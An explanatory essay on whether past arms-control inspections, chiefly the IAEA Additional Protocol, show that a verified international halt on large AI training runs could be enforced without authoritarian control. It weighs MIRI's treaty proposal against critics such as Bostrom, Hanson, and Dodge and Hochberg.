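# Intrusive arms-control inspections and national sovereignty: what the record shows and how far it applies to data centers

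## The objection, the answer from arms control, and how to test it

In an arms-control inspection, foreign or international officials visit a place that a state would otherwise keep closed to them, such as a uranium plant, a chemical factory or a missile base, to check whether the state is keeping an agreement. Governments have admitted inspectors for decades, usually reluctantly, and under rules that limit where the inspectors go and what they see. Some people want governments to agree on an international halt to the most advanced AI, and they cite these inspections as evidence that states could enforce a halt without creating a tyranny.

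The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has published a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until someone could do so safely, which might take decades.

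The objection to such plans is that a ban on advanced AI would need surveillance pervasive enough to reliably find hidden projects, since a single one could defeat the ban. Whoever ran that surveillance would gain a dangerous amount of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that a general capacity to protect civilization from its worst possible inventions would require "extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance". *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reposted more practical questions from the policy writer Dean Ball. If only the United States and China stopped, would they need capital controls to keep investors from funding laboratories elsewhere? Would they have to revoke researchers' passports? Ball pointed out that autocracies commonly do both.

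The answer from arms control is that states already accept intrusive inspection of dangerous technology without becoming police states or subjects of a world government. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed US–China deal under which chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with governments and admit inspectors. It compares the plan to similar rules that American makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax already follow, which cause paperwork and shortages but no loss of political freedom. A talk on a superintelligence treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, makes the more modest claim that states have done comparable things to some extent, but that the proposal is not normal.

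Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, such as centralizing AI infrastructure and tracking researchers. They reply that an unregulated race would be worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. The arms-control answer is instead a claim about how inspection has affected the states that accepted it, so historical evidence can bear on it directly.

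### Three inspection regimes

Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA's web page *Additional Protocol* explains that Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that this worked much less well for what a state hid than for what it declared. In May 1997 the agency's board therefore approved a model for a further, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia have since joined the states with a protocol, according to the European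 Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and has 193 parties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites. Any party that suspects another of cheating may also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory (IDSA, *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*). This convention is also in force. In November 2026, while its members were meeting, the OPCW's director-general reported that teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, left over from the Assad government's undeclared arsenal (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

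New START had only two parties, the United States and Russia, and no international inspectorate. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases and facilities up to 18 times a year at short notice. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

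### What inspectors would look for in AI

A data center is a building that houses racks of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The data centers relevant here contain AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic behind modern AI. A common AI chip, NVIDIA's H100, cost about $30,000 in 2025 and draws about as much electricity as an average American home, according to MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. The largest data centers in 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

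Companies use these chips to train models and to run them. During training, the computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. For a leading model, this takes months on a great many chips working together. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference and needs far less hardware at a time. A treaty that permits inference but forbids large-scale training therefore has to distinguish between two uses of the same machines.

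Proposals measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

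The size of a cluster matters because it determines how long a large computation takes. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, which real training runs do not reach, 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, while 100,000 chips would need less than three hours.

Large clusters are also the easiest to find. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, gives off a distinctive heat signature and shows up on satellite images. Few companies can make the chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds one of the essential machines. Phones and laptops are a poor substitute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. MIRI's *How would stopping everyone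 be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* therefore proposes closing some enormous data centers and ending production of the best chips, which it says most people would hardly notice.

MIRI acknowledges that this reply holds only for a limited time. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a limit on training computation would have to fall 27-fold in three years to keep out the same models. The paper introduced in *Is a pause enforceable?* looks for the resulting "breakdown point", the size of training run below which enforcement fails.

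The strength of the objection's claim about pervasive surveillance depends on how small a thing inspectors must find. The claim is weak for a site the size of a warehouse complex, much stronger for 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total and fit in a couple of server cabinets, and stronger still for home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer machines would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They propose slowing algorithmic progress instead by restricting research, which shifts some of the monitoring from machines to people.

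### Two senses of sovereignty

People who say that inspections violate sovereignty may mean legal sovereignty or practical sovereignty. Legal sovereignty is a state's right to accept, refuse or leave a treaty. Practical sovereignty is its control over what happens on its territory, including who enters its laboratories and bases.

A state exercises its legal right when it signs a treaty that limits its practical control, much as a person can use the freedom to sign contracts to take on a binding debt. A draft final document for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, called concluding an Additional Protocol a state's "sovereign decision" and the protocol, once in force, "a legal obligation". New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

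Iran has twice applied an Additional Protocol and then stopped. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015, updated in 2022), Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and never ratified it, but applied it until 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the world powers, then stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's instructions. But the European Union told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that Iran could not suspend its underlying safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In the same statement, the EU complained that Iran was nonetheless refusing to cooperate, which left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared.

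Conversely, a government may be legally free to decline an inspection but unable to do so in practice. The Center notes that some states ratify an Additional Protocol because other states demand it in return for nuclear cooperation. Most people would not call that coercion. MIRI's draft treaty would go much further. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips without special authorization, and if credible evidence showed them working toward superintelligence, members could, as a last resort, destroy the hardware by military force. A signature given under that threat would satisfy the legal sense of sovereignty but would be little evidence of practical sovereignty, so proof of formal consent cannot settle the dispute.

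### Three routes to authoritarian control, and what would count as evidence

Authoritarian control is power that the people or states under it cannot effectively contest, limit or remove. A state can lose practical sovereignty without falling under such control, as long as it can still bargain, refuse or leave. Monitoring could lead to authoritarian control by three routes, and a monitoring regime that is safe on one might be dangerous on another.

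A treaty could give a government more power over its own citizens. To comply, the government has to know what its companies and scientists are doing, so it passes laws, collects records and acquires rights of entry, which it may then use for other purposes. Under an AI treaty, this could extend to individuals. MIRI's draft lists, among possible methods, monitoring the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work on forbidden research. Ball's capital controls and passports also belong here, although they are barriers to exit rather than inspections, and a treaty that nearly all states had joined would need them less. Strong evidence for this route would be a security service using a treaty law against critics, or emergency powers that outlasted their purpose. Laws that reached only licensed firms and sites, with courts able to refuse a search, would be evidence against it. A country's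 slide into autocracy some years after joining a treaty would count only if the treaty's powers were among the means its government used, because governments turn authoritarian for many reasons.

The inspecting body could also gain power over states. In MIRI's draft, the head of a new international agency could immediately change the limits on training and the boundaries of forbidden research if delay posed a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days before a council of 15 states had to approve it. Historical evidence of this danger would be an inspectorate that widened its own mandate, punished states on its own authority or kept members from leaving. If states have instead turned inspectors away, underfunded them or withdrawn, the danger looks small, but so does the inspectors' ability to catch violators.

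Finally, strong states could use inspections to dominate weak ones under cover of a body that looks neutral. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, arguing that nothing works without them. Signs of domination would include inspectors visiting weak states but not powerful ones, findings reaching a foreign intelligence service, and reports being used as a pretext for attack. Evidence against domination would include equal and reciprocal visits, like those under New START, and cases in which a weaker state blocked something a stronger one wanted.

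The absence of tyranny is weak evidence about any of these routes if the inspections were weak. No party requested a challenge inspection in the first two decades of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so such inspections had no chance to cause oppression. Suppose one view holds that truly intrusive monitoring pushes one state in five toward authoritarian control, and a rival view holds that it never does. If ten states underwent such monitoring and none moved toward authoritarian control, the probability of that result would be about 11% on the first view (0.8 to the tenth power, treating the states as independent) and 100% on the second. The evidence would favor the second view by about nine to one. But if the inspections in all ten states were too limited to affect anyone's power, both views would predict the same result, so it would not favor either.

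Inspectors' actual powers therefore matter as much as what happened to the states they visited. The best evidence for the arms-control answer would be inspections that were strong enough to expose a determined cheat but still left governments and citizens able to resist them. Abuse that resulted from weak inspections would count against that answer, because stronger inspections would presumably create more opportunities for abuse.

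## Four views of what the inspection record shows

People have drawn at least four conclusions from the history of arms-control inspection. Some find it reassuring. Others call it a poor guide to AI, because controlling computers would concentrate power in a way that controlling uranium did not. Skeptics of arms control think inspections restrain only the states that would have complied anyway. Critics of the nuclear order, including Indian governments, object that inspections burden weak states and spare strong ones. Someone could consistently hold several of these views, believing that nuclear inspection did liberty no harm, that inspecting data centers would, and that some governments would cheat in either case.

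### The record is reassuring

Scher and colleagues argue that governments already use many of the powers their proposed agreement needs. The United States controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities, restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, some of it of its own people. Enforcing the agreement would combine powers like these with some new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of the plan, but they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse for freedom.

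Of the precedents on that list, nuclear inspection supports the argument well, because the government enters licensed plants and people who don't own one are never inspected. Domestic surveillance is a poor precedent. Civil-liberties groups regard it as an abuse in itself, and it shows at most that a country can have a good deal of surveillance and remain a democracy.

Scher and colleagues would rely on multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency where the agreement expanded a government's power at home. Other parts of their plan suggest what narrow authority would mean. Small training runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, and the research ban would cover work toward more capable general AI but not specialized systems such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research,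 and they would monitor that research through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. They hope to keep these methods non-invasive, which is hard to reconcile with intelligence gathering. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but they could visit less often if engineers managed to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

The plan mainly restricts training, but delay would broaden it. Once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive. The comparison with nuclear plants therefore applies to an AI treaty that governments adopt before anyone trains such a model.

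Supporters of a pause also make a simpler argument from history. They point out that governments control nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons and, in most countries, even conventional weapons, and that this has not led to global totalitarianism. They add that large data centers are, for now, no harder to control. The historical observation is correct, and it shows that international control of a dangerous technology need not end in tyranny. But the examples involve very different amounts of inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so it is not evidence of how inspectors affect a country's freedom. Nuclear safeguards are much better evidence, because inspectors have visited reactors and enrichment plants under them for decades.

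Aaron Scher, one of the proposal's four authors, draws a more limited conclusion from the precedents. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he uses them to rebut the idea that regulating AI is crazy, but warns his audience that they don't guarantee everything will be fine. Verifying the research ban is the part of the plan least like counting warheads, and Scher considers it one of the plan's weak points.

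He does think AI might be easier to control than nuclear arms in one respect. A state that builds nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its rivals, whereas a state that built a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy itself along with them. Governments that believed this would have selfish reasons to keep the treaty, and inspectors would need less power over them, but many governments do not believe it yet.

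### AI monitoring would concentrate power as weapons inspection did not

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. He spends most of the paper weighing the risk of a catastrophe against the deaths that better medicine could prevent. Near the end, he lists ways a pause might backfire, including a scenario in which enforcement requires "a strong control apparatus" and the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction.

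He then compares three kinds of pause. A company with a technical lead could use it to take extra precautions, a pause that needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government could impose a moratorium on its own companies, but if it exempted national security, work would move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that leaders already in office would use AI to escape the limits on their power. An international prohibition with effective verification might avoid that danger by also forbidding military projects. But because AI development could not continue anywhere, a temporary halt could become permanent, and the enforcement regime would carry "some risk of eventually leading towards some sort of global totalitarian system". Bostrom thinks looser enforcement would not solve the problem, because development would continue in the least cooperative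 states and in secret programs.

So the same inspections might prevent one kind of tyranny while making another possible. Bostrom hedges this claim heavily and does not base it on the history of inspection. He calls his sketch of the options "the merest schematics" and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also sees a smaller role for inspectors. If American and Chinese projects were about even as dangerous systems approached, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centers were idle. His worry about totalitarianism concerns tight global enforcement, and he is especially wary of an international body with broad discretion over timing, which could keep finding reasons to extend the halt.

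Other critics argue that controlling AI chips would give governments more power than controlling uranium does. Uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can make sure that a reactor's fuel goes to electricity without knowing anything about the people who use it. AI chips have countless uses, so whoever decides who may use them decides a great deal about the economy. The critics argue that the body in charge would be powerful both because controls strict enough to work would have to reach far and because computing is so valuable. They also doubt that anyone could single out the risky computing without prying into the rest. They would accept milder measures, such as some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers. They think strict controls are most dangerous at a time when democracies are weakening and leaders are more likely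 to abuse them.

The uranium argument is weaker against a treaty that stops only large training runs. If inspectors can tell training from inference without reading what users type, inspections could affect people who chat with a permitted model about as little as nuclear inspections affect people who use electricity from nuclear plants.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an earlier essay, goes further than Bostrom. It argues that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny", which it counts as itself a threat to humanity's whole future.

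The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), describes how a modest regime might grow into an immense one. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years; at the threefold rate it would cost about $37,000. Each year, more countries, companies and other organizations could therefore afford AI of any given power, and regulators trying to control AI of that power would have to watch all of them. They would begin with specialized chips and data centers and move on to other kinds. Hanson sees no natural line between AI and other software where they would stop, and he notes that agencies have often widened their scope even without changes in technology or public opinion.

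Regulators could instead watch only the most powerful systems of the day and stop controlling older ones. Hanson thinks the scope of regulation would still expand if the rules stopped the leading systems from improving, because more and more actors would become able to build systems that powerful. He argues that even lighter rules would "in effect require a world government" because they would have to bind many nations. So far the world has mostly given global regulators weak powers, such as scolding or nudging.

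This forecast assumes that costs would keep falling under a treaty as they have without one. Scher and colleagues would forbid much of the research behind the fall, but this partly supports Hanson's point, because researchers would then have to be monitored too. His estimate also concerns the cost of using AI, and a treaty that limits training would not need to track every cheap copy of a permitted model.

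His remark about weak regulators is harder to answer. If he is right, nuclear and chemical inspectors may have left states free because they lacked the power to do otherwise, and an AI regulator strong enough to succeed would be something new. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives a compatible description of the IAEA, which inspects, weighs evidence and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone. Enforcement depends on the United Nations Security Council and individual governments. Someone who finds the record reassuring could reply that this design is worth copying because it separates the people who find violations from the people who decide what to do about them. The design does not ensure, however, that anyone will act on a violation.

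Some supporters of restraint share the worry about concentrated power. Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity should at least give itself the option of slowing down. But he is "most centrally concerned" that many international versions of restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development, and that some would unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe. An agency enforcing a halt needs to know that nothing forbidden is happening, while one approving new systems would probably have to examine their algorithms, and the participating countries might end up sharing secrets and merging their projects.

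Scher and colleagues would eventually face this problem, because one of their possible conditions for lifting the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Wasil discusses a related proposal from Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, in which one joint laboratory would do the world's research on superintelligence and governments would forbid it everywhere else. Nothing in the inspection record corresponds to that arrangement, since IAEA inspectors visit reactors that others operate rather than running the world's only reactor themselves.

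### Inspection restrains only those who already obey the law

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, fear that a treaty would control too little, and only on one side. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American companies would more or less obey an agreement on AI because US law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese laboratories did not. They infer that "Beijing intends to cheat" from China's conduct under trade agreements and other autocracies' conduct under arms treaties. They add that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed its competitors while it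 sped up.

Their earliest precedent is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. They say the Soviet Union and then Russia had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. The side that complied also learned less about the restricted weapons than the side that kept developing them. They also cite as a warning the "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, in which President Eisenhower proposed pooling nuclear materials and expertise under what became the IAEA. Some of the technology and trained people from such arrangements ended up in weapons programs.

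Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI gives inspectors nothing to count. The same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein without any change that an inventory would record. They say the competition depends on computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they consider none of these "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. They want the United States to deny China and its allies advanced AI as broadly as possible, and to develop its own as quickly as it can.

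Versailles supports their case less than it seems to. If the other powers already knew of the violations, the failure was in enforcement, and better inspectors would not have helped. Wasil's account of Iran is a partial counterexample, because it shows an autocracy making real concessions under inspection. After whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear program, IAEA inspectors investigated, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and the sanctions that followed led to negotiations. Iran then agreed to cut back its program and accept extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States, a country with the rule of law, was the first to withdraw, two years later.

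The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would also need a great deal of monitoring. They would control chips, including those that buyers already own, as well as cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people. They admit that the present controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Enforcing an embargo and verifying a treaty both require finding hidden chips, but the target of an embargo has not agreed to let anyone in. If inspectors could not find the chips under a treaty, customs officers and spies should be even less able to find them under an embargo.

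Their argument does weaken one inference from the record. A government that hides whatever it likes from inspectors has kept its practical sovereignty by cheating, so its continued independence doesn't show that effective inspection would have been harmless.

### Inspection burdens weak states and spares strong ones

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and requires its other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament. More than fifty years later, they still have their arsenals, and most of the burden of inspection falls on states without nuclear weapons. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, then built nuclear weapons and gained international standing.

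People who share India's objection see the power to inspect as political power. Whoever writes the rules decides what counts as a violation, whom the inspectors visit and whether the accused can appeal. They cite a study of 128 arms-control agreements in which monitoring powers and compliance burdens rose together, while the power to contest a finding lagged behind. They think inspections are more likely to create a hierarchy among states than dictatorship within them.

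They also see a trade-off between membership and access. Agreements between two parties have tended to include the strongest inspections, while broader ones have offered more consultation and weaker inspection powers. An "IAEA for AI" with nearly universal membership might therefore give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure, but leave real inspection and the definition of compliance to the few countries that own the computers. This would be unfair and might not last. States that have obligations but no authority may decide, as India did, that they would be safer with the technology than with the treaty. With AI, those states would be mistaken if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, since building their own would not protect them. But they would still have to be convinced of the danger, and an agency they believe serves other countries would struggle to convince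 them.

Wasil's examples from the Chemical Weapons Convention lend this view some support. In 2021, after finding Syria in violation, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, backed Syria there and blocked stricter measures. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations when Wasil wrote in November 2024. These cases show unequal enforcement, although the convention, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exposes every party to the same inspections on paper.

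The proposal by Scher and colleagues would be unequal in another way. The United States and China would have to open their own data centers and would probably receive many of the inspectors, since most leading AI development happens there. But they would also govern the agreement, at least at first, because rules are easier to change with fewer members. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. A poor country with very few chips might rarely be inspected and still have no say in what it was allowed to build.

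### The questions that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about AI systems that do not exist yet, so history will not resolve that part. The rest depends on four questions for which there is evidence.

1. How intrusive were the inspections? Inspectors who entered secret sites at short notice, against a government's wishes, tested its sovereignty in a way that inspectors who toured declared plants by appointment did not. The reassuring view needs cases of the former kind. Dodge and Hochberg would expect such access to have failed wherever a determined cheat had something to hide.

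2. Did power grow by any of the three routes to authoritarian control? Bostrom and Hanson are mainly concerned with what governments or a global regulator might become, while India's complaint is about strong states dominating weak ones. A clean record on one route would not answer a complaint about another.

3. Did sovereignty survive only because inspection was weak? Hanson's argument suggests that it did. The best evidence against him would be a state that inspectors caught in a violation and that could still bargain, refuse or leave afterward. If every state that kept its freedom of action also kept its secrets, he would have the better of the argument.

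4. Do data centers resemble the sites that inspectors visited? Critics of chip controls and Dodge and Hochberg agree that they do not, and draw opposite lessons. The critics expect monitoring to reach too far, and Dodge and Hochberg expect it to achieve nothing. A bad treaty could manage both, by prying into harmless computing while missing the secret project.

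## IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol

Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly compared the uranium and plutonium they measured with a government's records. If a fuel plant's records show 500 kilograms of uranium and the inspectors find 497, the other three are called "material unaccounted for". That uranium may be stuck in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors did their routine checks at agreed points inside the plant and could make some of these checks without warning.

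*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes how badly this auditing failed in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement, which it broke by running a secret weapons program. Some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The agreement essentially confined inspectors to points inside declared facilities and gave them little information about nuclear work anywhere else in the country. The program came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council imposed far harsher inspections on it.

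### What governments fought over

The agency arguably had the legal power it needed all along. In September 1991 the United States told the IAEA's General Conference that the standard agreement had long provided for special inspections of undeclared facilities, and that states should let the agency use this authority fully. According to the second volume of the Brookhaven history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), the agency's staff set out two ways to read the existing agreements in 1995. On the broad reading, the agency had a duty to verify that a state had declared everything, so it must have whatever powers that duty required. On the narrow reading, it had only the powers that a state had explicitly granted.

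Spain leaned toward the broad reading and suggested that the agency's board might issue a declaration interpreting the agreements. Egypt wanted the narrow reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said measures going beyond the existing agreements would need an additional, explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, also said some measures needed new authority. The staff answered that they should not read more into the agreements than was clearly there, since each was a bargain between the agency and a particular state. They also wanted something more lasting than informal permission, which a state could withdraw.

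The IAEA thus had a respectable argument for expanding its own powers but chose to ask states for consent. This is only modest evidence against the fear that international inspectorates inevitably widen their own mandates, because many of the governments that would have had to admit the inspectors sat on the agency's board and might have stopped it if it had tried. In the meantime, the board used its existing authority in 1992 to change what states had to report about the design of nuclear facilities and when they had to report it.

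Governments raised more specific objections too. Germany said in 1993 that it would have to check the early proposals against its national law. Some board members worried about national security. Constitutional law was a particular problem because a government can promise to open its own laboratories but may have no right to send foreign officials onto private property. Delegates also asked whether the protocol would oblige states to pass laws covering many private businesses that never handle nuclear material.

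Some governments with strong protections for private property cannot guarantee inspectors access to a private company's site, so the committee drafting the protocol used the phrase "every reasonable effort" in several articles. A government that cannot provide access has to try to satisfy the inspectors by other means. The phrase let these governments sign the protocol, but it also gave every other government an excuse to try other means instead of providing access.

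Commercial interests also shaped the protocol. States that mainly wanted to limit the cost of safeguards and the burden on industry compromised on trade and manufacturing with states that mainly wanted a stronger agency. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. Under the final text, states routinely report exports but confirm particular imports only when the IAEA asks, and inspectors do not systematically verify either. The lists of equipment leave out equipment for turning nuclear material into a bomb and dual-use items, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. States also declare the manufacturers of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts, but describe only the scale of their operations.

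The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved its text unchanged the next month. Rosenthal and colleagues call American leadership essential to this success, though readers may want to discount that judgment a little because the US Department of Energy paid for the history. They also mention that Iraq, whose cheating had prompted the reform, could not influence the talks because it had lost the war. The official minutes leave out the private bargaining, so the objections that governments put on record may not have been the ones that mattered most to them.

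### From declaration to inspection

*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the resulting model text, which first requires a much wider declaration. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, a state must describe every building on each of its nuclear sites, including what the building is for and, if that isn't obvious, what it contains. The state must also report uranium mines, makers of listed equipment, official plans for its nuclear industry over the next ten years, and government-backed research on making and processing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must make every reasonable effort to report the most sensitive private research, such as work on enriching uranium. Basic science is exempt. The state must update most of these entries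 each May.

The agency may then send inspectors to places beyond the ordinary checkpoints. The protocol calls this complementary access. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check every line of the declaration. Its access rights depend on the kind of place.

| Place | When inspectors may go | What they may do there | Can the state offer an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, with no need for suspicion | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals | No |
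| Uranium mines, stocks of unrefined uranium, certain nuclear waste | Selectively, with no need for suspicion | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records about the material | No |
| Declared research without nuclear material, makers of listed equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | Yes, if it cannot provide access |
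| Anywhere else in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open | Yes, if it cannot provide access |

The provision in the table's last row is the most radical in the protocol because it makes no exception for military bases or private land, but it also gives inspectors their weakest rights.

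Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating their reasons and what they plan to do. If they are already on a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. When the agency has found an inconsistency, it must usually let the state explain before asking for access. It can ask for access first if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still may not draw a conclusion before hearing the explanation.

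Environmental sampling makes short visits useful. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or vegetation, and a laboratory looks for traces of nuclear material. A government can empty a room in a day, but microscopic particles are much harder to remove. During complementary access that began in 2019, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places that Iran had never declared. Routine inspections under ordinary safeguards would not have covered any of them. The protocol also provides for sampling across a wide area to look for hidden nuclear facilities, but the agency may not request this until its board has approved the method.

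A state can ask for managed access for safety or physical security, to protect commercially sensitive information, or to prevent the spread of knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. The last is a concern because inspectors come from many countries, and a detailed look at an enrichment plant would be useful to several of their governments. But the arrangements must not stop the agency from giving credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. The state and the agency have to work out what access that requires in a particular room.

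### Two hours to open Building 9

Suppose a state has a research reactor on a site with twelve buildings, and has described Building 9 as a store for spare pumps. Satellite images show new cooling units and a new heavy power line at the building, which stored pumps don't need. During a routine visit to the reactor, inspectors give their hosts a written request at 9 a.m. to enter Building 9 at 11 a.m.

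If satellite images show something odd at a building on a declared site, the IAEA can inspect it as a selective check, without mentioning the images or accusing the state of anything. If it instead gives the oddity as its reason, the state can ask for a chance to explain first. The agency would then have to wait or argue that the delay would give the state time to clear out the building.

The state can insist that its officials accompany the inspectors and that they visit during working hours. It can turn away an inspector it has never accepted, since the protocol gives it three months to reject anyone the agency proposes. If Building 9 really contains a new pump design, the state can ask for managed access and perhaps cover the pumps or keep the inspectors on a marked path. It can also object if they start reading files or questioning the staff, because the protocol doesn't list either activity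 for this kind of place.

The inspectors can insist on entering Building 9, and their escorts may not take them to Building 10 instead or delay them. Inside, they can look around, use a radiation detector and wipe surfaces for samples. If covers hide so much that the inspectors could not tell a pump store from a small enrichment workshop, they can refuse the arrangement. A likely compromise is to leave the pumps covered and let the inspectors take samples from the floor, benches and ventilation ducts. The agency must then tell the state what it did within 60 days and report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

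The protocol gives inspectors no power to force their way in. If a state refuses access, the agency can only report the refusal. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported in November 2026 that the agency had had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since the war of June 2025. A refusal is still informative because a state is entitled to shield equipment such as pumps during an inspection. If it keeps inspectors out entirely, it can no longer use the need to protect that equipment as its most innocent excuse.

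A less obvious weakness is that the state draws the boundary of the site. If it had left Building 9 outside that boundary, inspectors would need an unresolved question to justify a visit and would have to give a day's notice, and the state could say that it was unable to provide access. The agency could still ask what a building that seems to serve the site is used for, and ask to take samples there. The protocol therefore closes most of the gap that Iraq exploited by working in buildings next to those being inspected, but a determined government could still delay the inspectors.

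### How often inspectors use these powers

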